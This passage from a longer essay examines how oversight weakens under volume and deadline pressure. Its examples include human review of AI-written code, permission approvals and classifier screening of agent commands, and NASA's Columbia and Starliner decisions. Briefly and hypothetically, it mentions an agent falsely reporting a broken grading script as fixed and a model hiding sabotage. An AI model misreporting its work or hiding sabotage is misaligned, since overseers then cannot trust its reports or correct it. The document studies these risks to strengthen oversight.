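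None of this proves that penalties fail, because Charlotin's database records only the filings in which something went wrong, and nobody counts the ones that worried lawyers corrected before submitting them. Lawyers' use of AI has also been growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates had used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. With more use and fewer new cases, the failure rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen. Better models, fear of sanctions and free citation checkers may all have contributed.

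Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves might help to separate these causes, because only lawyers can lose a licence. If professional discipline were causing the decline, cases involving lawyers should be falling faster. But Robert's quarterly figures combine the two groups. Even a clear difference would leave doubt about the cause, since lawyers can also afford better software.

### Answering for the work in an experiment

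Experiments can provide the comparison that court records lack. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid, and told them which part of their performance they would have to answer for. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to answer for other things, such as responding quickly, did not have this effect. Team members who answer mainly for the release date are closer to the students who had to be quick.

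An experiment with 52 students is consistent with this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, participants identified targets in simulated combat using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among participants who were held accountable.

In the 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more inclined to say they feel accountable. Pilots may have responded less than students because they already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so,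 lawyers and safety researchers, who also start with a strong sense of duty, may gain less from extra accountability than students do.

### Before the result or after it

The students knew before they started that they would have to answer for their accuracy. Lawyers know that too, but in practice a court asks a lawyer how she checked her citations only after someone has found a fake case. Her firm could instead tell her that a colleague will pick three citations the day before filing and ask her to show how she verified each one. She would then have to explain how she checked whether or not she had missed anything.

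Psychologists have often favoured this second approach, arguing that people who must explain their method think more carefully, while people judged on results become defensive. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than people accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for their reasoning did share more of what they knew, though.

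The forecasters could learn from their results because they could see whether the events they predicted happened. Lawyers get some of this feedback, since an opponent has every reason to look up the cases they cite. Safety researchers seldom get it, so a team has few bad results by which to judge them. Punishing researchers for the few that come to light would also give them a reason to keep quiet about the next one. For most safety work, then, it seems better to hold researchers accountable for how they check their work than for how it turns out, even though the forecasting tournament is evidence against this as a general rule.

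Verification can easily turn into a formality. UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include a statement that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can sign that statement as carelessly as she signs the brief. A stricter rule would make her copy each case's title, court and date from an official record and set them beside her citation. At Latham, copying the title from the journal's own page would have put the real title next to the false one.

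Software can do much of this copying and comparing, as the conferences found, and fatigue before a deadline does not affect it. A safety team could use a script to confirm that every passage quoted in its system card appears word for word in the cited transcript. Somebody still has to read the transcript, because the script would not detect a genuine quotation that gives a false picture of what the model did, just as a citation checker would not have flagged the real cases that Brinsa's lawyer misdescribed.

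## Engineers reviewing more AI-written code than they can read

AI models now produce code faster than people can read it. A lawyer can look up every citation in a brief in an hour or so, but an engineer who reviews code at an AI company may not be able to read everything she is responsible for. Her team's checks can weaken without anyone deciding to check less, even if she works as carefully and for as many hours as before.

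By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But reviewers have to read all of that code, including the padding, and Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck.

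### Twenty hours of review for eight times the code

A hypothetical team makes 40 code changes a week. A full review takes 30 minutes, so reviewing everything takes 20 hours. One change in twenty contains a serious defect, and a full review catches 70% of those defects. On average, the team produces two serious defects a week and misses 0.6 of them if it reviews everything.

AI agents then raise the output to 320 changes a week, but the reviewers still have only 20 hours. If they divide the time equally, each change gets less than four minutes. If they still spend 30 minutes on each, they can review 40 changes and must let 280 through unread. At the same defect rate, the 320 changes contain 16 serious defects. Forty changes picked at random contain two of them, and the reviewers catch 1.4. The other 14.6 get through, which is 24 times as many as before, although the team makes only eight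 times as many changes.

The team would find little warning in its records, because reviewers still work 20 hours a week and catch 1.4 defects, as they did before the team used agents.

Reviewers can catch many more serious defects by choosing which changes to read. Suppose they pick the 40 riskiest, such as changes to grading scripts or access controls, and these contain half of the serious defects. They now catch four times as many in the same 20 hours.

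| Changes per week | Changes reviewed in full | Review hours | Serious defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All 40 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 320 | 40 at random | 20 | 14.6 |
| 320 | The 40 riskiest | 20 | 10.4 |
| 320 | All 320 | 160 | 4.8 |

Even four people reviewing full time would miss eight times as many defects as the original team, because a full review overlooks 30% of them. Better code would help more, but if reviewers can read only 40 randomly chosen changes, the defect rate would have to fall from one in 20 to roughly one in 500 to bring missed defects back down to 0.6.

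Skimming everything might work better than the table suggests, because some defects, such as a password left in the code, are obvious within a minute. But a grading script that gives zero to any solution with a long log probably takes the full half hour to catch. The weakness of sorting by risk is that someone may misjudge it. To check for this, the team could use four of its 40 reviews on changes it had rated safe, but with these numbers it would find a defect among them only about once every twelve weeks.

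### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a real, medium-sized software company that went through a milder version of this change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which someone normally reviews before it is merged. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

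By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers had come to cover a larger share of changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company had defined success as the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect any of this.

The best evidence that the lighter review did no harm is that engineers did not reverse or repair a larger share of changes after merging them. Perhaps people had been reading code that did not need it, or the automated reviewers caught the faults that people no longer did. But with twice as many changes, the same share still means about twice as many faulty ones, and it includes only the faults somebody noticed. A software firm's customers also complain when something breaks, whereas a safety team may never receive a complaint about a faulty evaluation script.

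### What reviewers do with agents' code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub repositories in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. About 61% received no review. AI agents alone reviewed most of the others, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total.

That figure is less alarming given that many human-written changes go unreviewed too. In the same repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. But they commented less on the agents' work. Among pull requests that received any review, human-written ones averaged about 1.1 comments of human feedback and agents' averaged about 0.6, even counting remarks as brief as "thanks". More than a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test.

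Some changes are merged too fast for a normal review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being created. Some developers may have read the code in their own editors first, so this is not a count of unread changes. On the other hand, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that bot comments can make a change look more thoroughly reviewed than it was.

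Reviewers who engage may work harder on AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they had 11.8% more rounds of discussion about it than about human-written code.

Reviewers may not stay that careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell in the same repositories, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

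Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, arguing that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is weaker than their data, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write, so fewer comments need not mean less reading. It can also be sensible to read a reliable author's work more quickly. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and the agents they compared all received updates that year. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests that backlogs were growing. Reviewers clearly became more approving with experience, but nobody knows whether they missed more defects.

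### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Reviewers may not know whether they are missing defects. Developers have misjudged how AI affects the time their own work takes, which is much easier to observe than missed defects.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. Experts in economics and machine learning had also wrongly predicted that AI would cut the time, by 39% and 38% respectively, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

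That slowdown has since disappeared. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut task times by 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers, although both results are also consistent with no effect. The true gains are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

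The gap between belief and measurement may well remain. In METR's (2026) survey, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for AI's effect on the value of their work, and METR suspects they had the earlier trial in mind. That is mildly encouraging for safety teams because it suggests that people who know about a bias may adjust their opinions, but the survey could not show whose estimates were most accurate.

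METR studied speed, which developers can check against a clock. Reviewers have no similar way to check their own attention, so feeling that they are still reading carefully is weak evidence that they are.

### Approving an agent's next step

People also check agents while they work. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they were willing to refuse. The high approval rate alone does not prove that users had stopped reading the requests, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

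Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each coding session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI classifier screens each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

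Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people probably take more care with their own systems. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

In usage data that Anthropic collected up to early 2026, new users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, which may be a better use of their attention.

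Expert users also have more to watch. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a classifier to rate each user's expertise at the task. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Experts' sessions succeeded more often, so delegating more does not seem to have hurt them. But watching for problems works only when the problems are visible, and a test can measure the wrong thing without producing an error.

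### How agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents. A user has to pursue her own goal, judge whether each action is safe and keep track of a long plan, while the agent produces reasoning and results faster than she can follow. So she takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper also argues that the more work she hands over, the less she understands when she has to step in, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

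Mitchell and colleagues also worry that training could lead users to check less, even if nobody intends it. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired users approve fluent summaries without checking them, training may reward models for confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next users will then check even less. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and does not measure it in any deployed agent.

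One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. That difference is real, but the claim about speed is less certain, because experienced Claude Code users appear to have adapted by interrupting it more often.

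Mitchell and colleagues propose changing both the software and the job. An agent would finish a sensible unit of work before presenting it for review, stopping for approval only before consequential steps. The organisation would rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. It could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, or watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may focus on meeting the targets instead of reviewing carefully. A reviewer could meet a time target by leaving a file open without reading it.

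Auto mode follows part of this advice by sparing users hundreds of routine requests. But users also see less of what the agent did along the way, so reviewers have more to catch in the finished change.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

Assigning that review to more experienced people is an obvious way to strengthen it. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for some customers, and more than 22,000 users reported problems. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors and described their safeguards as "not yet fully established".

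Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirements. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for how far the mistake spread. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a document for the internal meeting on the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected an error or softened an embarrassing finding.

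If Amazon's account is right, the engineer made a commission error, and a senior colleague who approved only code might never have seen the advice that led to the error. Correcting the wiki, or limiting how much damage one mistake could do, would have addressed the problem more directly than senior approval.

Sign-off also takes up the time of senior engineers, who have the least to spare. Suppose junior and mid-level engineers on the invented team submit 240 of its 320 weekly changes. A senior engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need 40 hours a week, and ten minutes is only a third of the time a full review takes. The rule might do more good by slowing everyone down, because engineers who have to wait for a senior colleague may submit fewer changes and explain them better. But a team trying to meet a release date will be reluctant to accept that delay.

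Developers who face this problem want broader help than an extra sign-off. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers there said it helped most when the organisation supported and resourced review, when code authors dealt with more problems before submitting a change, and when reviewers concentrated on what mattered most. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up, but this is only a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may have been the most likely to turn to AI.

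### AI reviewers that accept a tool's assurances

*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes dropping the human approval step. AI agents would approve each change after checking the test results, security scans and written reasoning, so nobody would have to wait days for a busy colleague. The proposal has some force if the alternative is a tired reviewer who approves changes without reading them carefully.

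Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs its engineers missed in past incidents, which supports using AI reviewers, at least as an addition to human review. If the same held for the invented team, the 14.6 missed defects would fall to about 9.7. But Anthropic was looking back at known failures, and it did not report how many false alarms Claude would have raised, which people would have had to deal with. Developers in the *Human-AI Synergy* study adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The AI suggestions they adopted also came with larger increases in code size and complexity, which leaves the next reviewer more to read.

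AI reviewers can over-rely on other tools much as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested eleven model configurations from four vendors on pairs of functions, one version with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. They attached notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, while others falsely listed a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

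False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. A model warned that a check was missing tended to look for it and find it, but it often accepted an assurance without looking. Skitka's students similarly tended to miss problems that their aid did not flag.

Liu and Gao studied single functions in two programming languages, and a reviewer with access to a whole project might do better. Still, coding agents routinely describe their own work in reassuring terms. Suppose an agent reports that its repaired grading script now handles long logs, when it actually scores them zero. A second agent may accept the report, and a researcher who sees that both agents agree may not open the script. Even with an AI reviewer, a team could come to accept code it does not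 understand, as Anthropic feared when Opus 4.6 was debugging its own tests.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new data. Liu and Gao had more success when they made verification a separate step. A model checked each note against the code, and the reviewing model was then given a list of the notes that had turned out to be false. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did no harm when the notes were true. For another, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. A safety team could copy the procedure by extracting every statement that something is safe or fixed and checking each one against the code before any human or AI reviewer relies on it.

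## Schedule pressure at NASA: Columbia, Starliner and independent technical authority

Checking every safety claim protects a team only if its managers allow the checks. In January 2003, NASA engineers asked for photographs of the space shuttle Columbia in orbit because a piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Managers refused the request. On 1 February, hot air entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

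The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident to NASA's history and culture as well as to the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. Computers played only a small part, but the accident shows how an organisation with many safety procedures can give up its checks to meet a deadline.

### A launch date more than a year away

Before Columbia's last flight, NASA was working towards a different launch, that of Node 2 on 19 February 2004. This module would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the date was realistic when NASA chose it in 2001. Delays then used up the spare time, but NASA kept the date. By late summer 2002, meeting it would take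 ten flights in less than 16 months.

Each month, the shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. To gain days, staff worked through holidays, did more tasks in parallel and cut back some testing. By December 2002, managers thought the launch would most probably be one to two months late, but they kept the target date.

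Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but the Board believed the workforce, who disagreed. One employee thought the date probably affected decisions subconsciously, even though nobody wanted it to.

Each concession added only a little risk. Suppose a programme makes ten of them, and each raises the chance of a serious failure by half a percentage point. Together they raise it by about five points, an increase managers might well refuse if it were proposed all at once.

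Columbia was part of the same schedule, even though this flight was not going to the station, because NASA planned to refit it for station flights as soon as it landed.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

The shuttle's heat-protection tiles were so fragile in places that a thumbnail could mark them. Its design rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. Yet the Board found photographic evidence of foam loss from the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. The shuttles kept landing safely, and staff came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights.

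Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near a point where the tank was attached to the shuttle. The ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with images good enough to tell, or about one in ten. Nobody noticed two of those seven losses at the time.

In October 2002, a piece about a foot long came off this ramp and damaged a booster rocket. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required staff to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead recorded it as an "action", with a report due after the next flight, and later postponed the report until after Columbia's flight. This was the first known case in which NASA noticed a loss from the ramp and did not classify it as an anomaly. A long delay to the next flight would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond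 their 180-day limit and made Node 2 late.

At the review before that next flight, NASA's head of safety questioned the claim that foam was "not a safety-of-flight issue". The participants changed the label to "accepted risk", but nobody modified the tank. The argument for flying was largely that foam had not dangerously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights.

That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if foam had a one in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on every flight, there would still be about a one in three chance of 112 flights without such a disaster. The safety office also estimated only a 1% chance that foam would come off the ramp again. At that rate, the chance of it happening at least once in the ten flights needed to reach Node 2 would be about 10%. At the rate the Board calculated, it was about 65%.

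Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for Columbia's mission, had attended the review without challenging its reasoning. During the mission, she called that reasoning "lousy".

### Three requests for photographs

Photo analysts saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, and none of their cameras had a clear view of the impact. Their chairman asked a shuttle manager to get pictures of the wing from the military. Engineers assessing the damage made two more requests on the sixth day, one through a contractor's manager and one in an email from Rodney Rocha, their team's co-leader.

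The military began preparing to take the images. Ham then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for them, and the managers said no. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that Ham never directly asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. The engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, but they could not, because they needed the images to find out how badly the foam had damaged the wing.

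Engineers normally have to show that a flight is safe, but the Board concluded that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof" by requiring these engineers to show that it was unsafe.

The burden of proof matters most when time is short. Suppose a safety team finds signs that a model may be hiding sabotage and needs four more days to confirm them, but the release is in two days. The company has to delay the release if it must show that the model is safe, but if the team must show that the model is dangerous, the release can go ahead, and a manager can win the argument just by refusing to move the date.

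Shuttle managers said they refused because turning Columbia towards the cameras would have interrupted its experiments and because they expected poor pictures. However, nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do. Ham also believed that little could be done about any damage, but NASA had not studied the question. The Board later described a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home.

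NASA had handled a similar strike very differently in 1988, when debris hit the shuttle Atlantis. Mission Control asked the crew on the second day of the flight to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, which made outside pictures more important.

Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he showed a printed copy to a colleague instead of sending it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Other engineers told the Board that they feared ridicule. Safety staff attended the meetings without challenging the analysis, and NASA's most senior safety official left the decision about pictures to shuttle managers.

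It is hard to say how much of this the schedule caused. Most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next flight, which she was also helping to manage. That flight had to launch on time to keep Node 2 on track. But NASA had called foam damage an accepted risk as early as 1992, long before it set the Node 2 date. The Board says only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the strike. The deadline probably gave them a strong reason to keep believing that foam damage was an acceptable risk.

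### Crater's alarming answer

Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, a Boeing model that predicted how deeply debris would cut into a heat tile. For a given type of foam and tile, its formula reduces to:

depth ∝ d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", d is the thickness of the debris and L is its length. V is the part of the debris's speed directed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. If the shape and speed stay the same, debris three times as thick cuts three times as deep.

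Engineers had tested the Crater formula on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches and considered it valid for debris up to 2 inches thick. The foam that hit Columbia was about 6 inches thick and about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, so nobody knew whether the formula still worked at that size.

The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it here. He did not consult the more experienced colleagues in California who until then had run or supervised these analyses. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the shuttle's aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry.

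The team discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small pieces, and because it did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. Both points were true, but those tests gave the engineers no basis for assuming that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times as large.

They made a similar adjustment for the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, one of which the foam had in fact hit. A formula based on tests with ice predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In the team's worst-case scenario, the foam struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that a panel would withstand an impact at up to that angle.

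Columbia's engineers overruled a warning from Crater, the reverse of the automation bias shown by the pilots who followed a machine's false alarm and shut down a healthy engine. Under pressure, people seem to favour the convenient answer, whether it comes from a machine or from someone arguing against it. If Crater had predicted a shallow scratch, the engineers would probably have paid less attention to its lack of testing on large debris. A safety team can protect itself by writing down, before it runs a test, when the test is valid and what result would stop a release.

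The engineers still wanted the pictures, so they were not trying to hide their doubts, but those doubts faded as the analysis moved up the hierarchy. The Board describes a slide with a title about test data indicating "conservatism" and, at the bottom, the difference in size between the foam and the test pieces. The engineers' 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the management team's meeting. Ham asked whether the damage was only a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair before the next flight, and the manager presenting the analysis agreed. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

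### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described much of this pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen these seals damaged on earlier flights. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen.

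The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the process through both accidents. It starts when a part behaves in a way the design does not allow. Engineers analyse the damage, decide that the shuttle can tolerate it and let the next flight go ahead. When the same damage occurs again, they treat it as expected. When somewhat worse damage occurs, they widen the range of damage they expect, which the Board compared to an elastic waistband. Eventually, people cite the flights that survived the damage as evidence that it is safe.

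Unlike complacent supervisors, who stop looking closely, NASA's engineers kept recording the damage and discussing it in formal reviews, and each decision seemed reasonable to them at the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate Challenger, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Board thought this comparison made sense only in hindsight, because the people involved did not believe they were risking a disaster. Normalisation is hard to catch because a team's records can look thorough even as it drifts towards an accident.

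A safety team might see one unexplained grading failure and, after five uneventful releases, cite those releases as proof that such failures are harmless.

Normalisation also leaves later critics without evidence. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because they feared that unusually cold weather would affect the seals. Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Like Columbia's engineers 17 years later, they had to prove that flying was unsafe. But they had no test data on cold seals, partly because NASA and the company had classed seal damage as a minor problem and had not made the tests a priority.

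### An authority without a schedule to keep

At the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme was responsible for its own schedule, costs and safety. It could also grant waivers, which are formal permissions to break a technical rule. The Board recommended moving technical decisions to an independent authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

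| Proposed arrangement | What happened before Columbia's loss |
|---|---|
| The authority decides what counts as an anomaly | Shuttle managers gave the October 2002 foam loss a milder label |
| Only the authority can waive a technical standard | The programme kept flying although foam losses broke its design rules |
| The authority independently verifies that a shuttle is ready | The readiness review accepted a case that Ham later called "lousy" |
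| Headquarters pays for the authority | Safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for money |

This arrangement would put the burden of proof back on the programme, where it belonged. The programme would have to persuade the authority to grant a waiver. If the evidence was missing, it would not get one, and the authority would not have to persuade it to delay.

One of the models for this proposal was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It keeps technical decisions separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and its leaders ask for dissenting opinions. If nobody dissents, management has to examine the decision critically itself.

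Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks launches for the US Air Force. The Board reported that 2.9% of the launches Aerospace checked failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. Some of that gap could come from differences in the rockets or in the money available for each launch, so it is a poor measure of what the independent checks achieved.

An independent authority can also be too cautious or wrong. The Board warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and can cause new failures. NASA already had many layers. Its readiness reviews required signatures from everyone responsible, and the Board thought this left nobody accountable. The proposed authority would at least make one group answerable for each waiver.

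Such a reform is also hard to sustain. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but left safety staff at its spaceflight centres under the centres' directors. It later cut its safety staff to save money and gave more of the work to contractors. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, and this success made the cuts easier to defend. The Board found that schedule pressure and a "silent safety program" had returned by 2003.

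### Starliner came home empty

NASA faced a similar decision about a crew's return in 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on 5 June with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. Propulsion problems extended the capsule's mission to 93 days, according to Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. CGTN (2026) reports that Starliner temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached the space station.

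NASA brought the capsule back without its crew in September. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station until March 2025, when they returned on a SpaceX mission, according to Smithsonian Magazine. This time, NASA did not go ahead with a crewed return while it was uncertain about the safety of the capsule. Starliner's return to Earth does not show that the astronauts should have been on board, because NASA had to decide before it knew the result.

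Waiting was also much easier with Starliner than it would have been with Columbia in 2003. Starliner's astronauts were living on a space station and another company could bring them home, while Columbia's crew had only the supplies on board. The outcome therefore doesn't show how much credit belongs to NASA's technical safeguards, the memory of Columbia or the availability of another spacecraft.

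NASA's investigation, published on 19 February 2026, was much more critical of what came before. CGTN reports that it blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification (the process of proving that equipment is fit to fly), missteps by leaders and a breakdown in culture. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", according to Scientific American. Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that investigators also found critical weaknesses in NASA's oversight of the work. In a NASA statement, Isaacman acknowledged that although Boeing built the capsule, NASA had "accepted it and launched two astronauts to space".

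The pressure on Starliner came from more than a deadline. Particle's *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*, a brief news summary, reports that Isaacman said NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews influenced its engineering and operational decisions. A second spacecraft is a sensible safeguard in case the first has to stop flying, but wanting one apparently gave people a reason to accept more risk on this flight. An AI company that believes it must stay ahead of less careful rivals could justify extra risk in a single release the same way.

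Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* reports that investigators described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the Starliner mission. Columbia's engineers had kept quiet partly because they feared ridicule, and bad behaviour in meetings gives people another reason not to speak up.

NASA also took 20 months from Starliner's launch to acknowledge how serious the flight had been. It retroactively classed the flight as a "Type A mishap", its highest category (NASASpaceflight, 2026), which also includes Columbia and Challenger (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026). According to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, the report was complete in November 2025, three months before NASA published it.

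On this evidence, NASA's checks were too weak when it accepted the capsule for a crewed flight, but they worked when it made the final decision about the return. Delaying the launch would have required someone to stop a programme that NASA badly wanted to succeed. By the time of the return, the problems were obvious and NASA had a safe alternative.

### What carries over to an AI company

An AI company can also set a release date that looks realistic at the time, then keep it as preparation falls behind. NASA needed the support of sceptical politicians, and AI companies fear losing customers to competitors. Both have to act on ambiguous evidence. Columbia's engineers did not know exactly where the foam had hit, and safety researchers often cannot tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. In both settings, people can point to a long run of launches without a disaster.

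The comparison with NASA is weaker on public accountability. After Columbia's loss, a 13-member investigation board with more than 120 staff spent nearly seven months on the case and published managers' emails. After Starliner, NASA arranged for an outside safety panel to brief Congress, according to NASASpaceflight. When an AI company decides on a release, no public regulator with the power to stop it takes part in the decision. Outside testers may see the model, but the company usually controls their access and makes the final decision. If a fault in an evaluation causes harm, there may be no visible accident to prompt an investigation.

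AI companies also work much faster than NASA. NASA had still not finished analyzing the foam loss of October 2002 when Columbia launched more than three months later. A company that releases models a few weeks apart may be testing the next one before it understands a problem with the last. After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months, whereas OpenAI's first pause in 2026 lasted two weeks.

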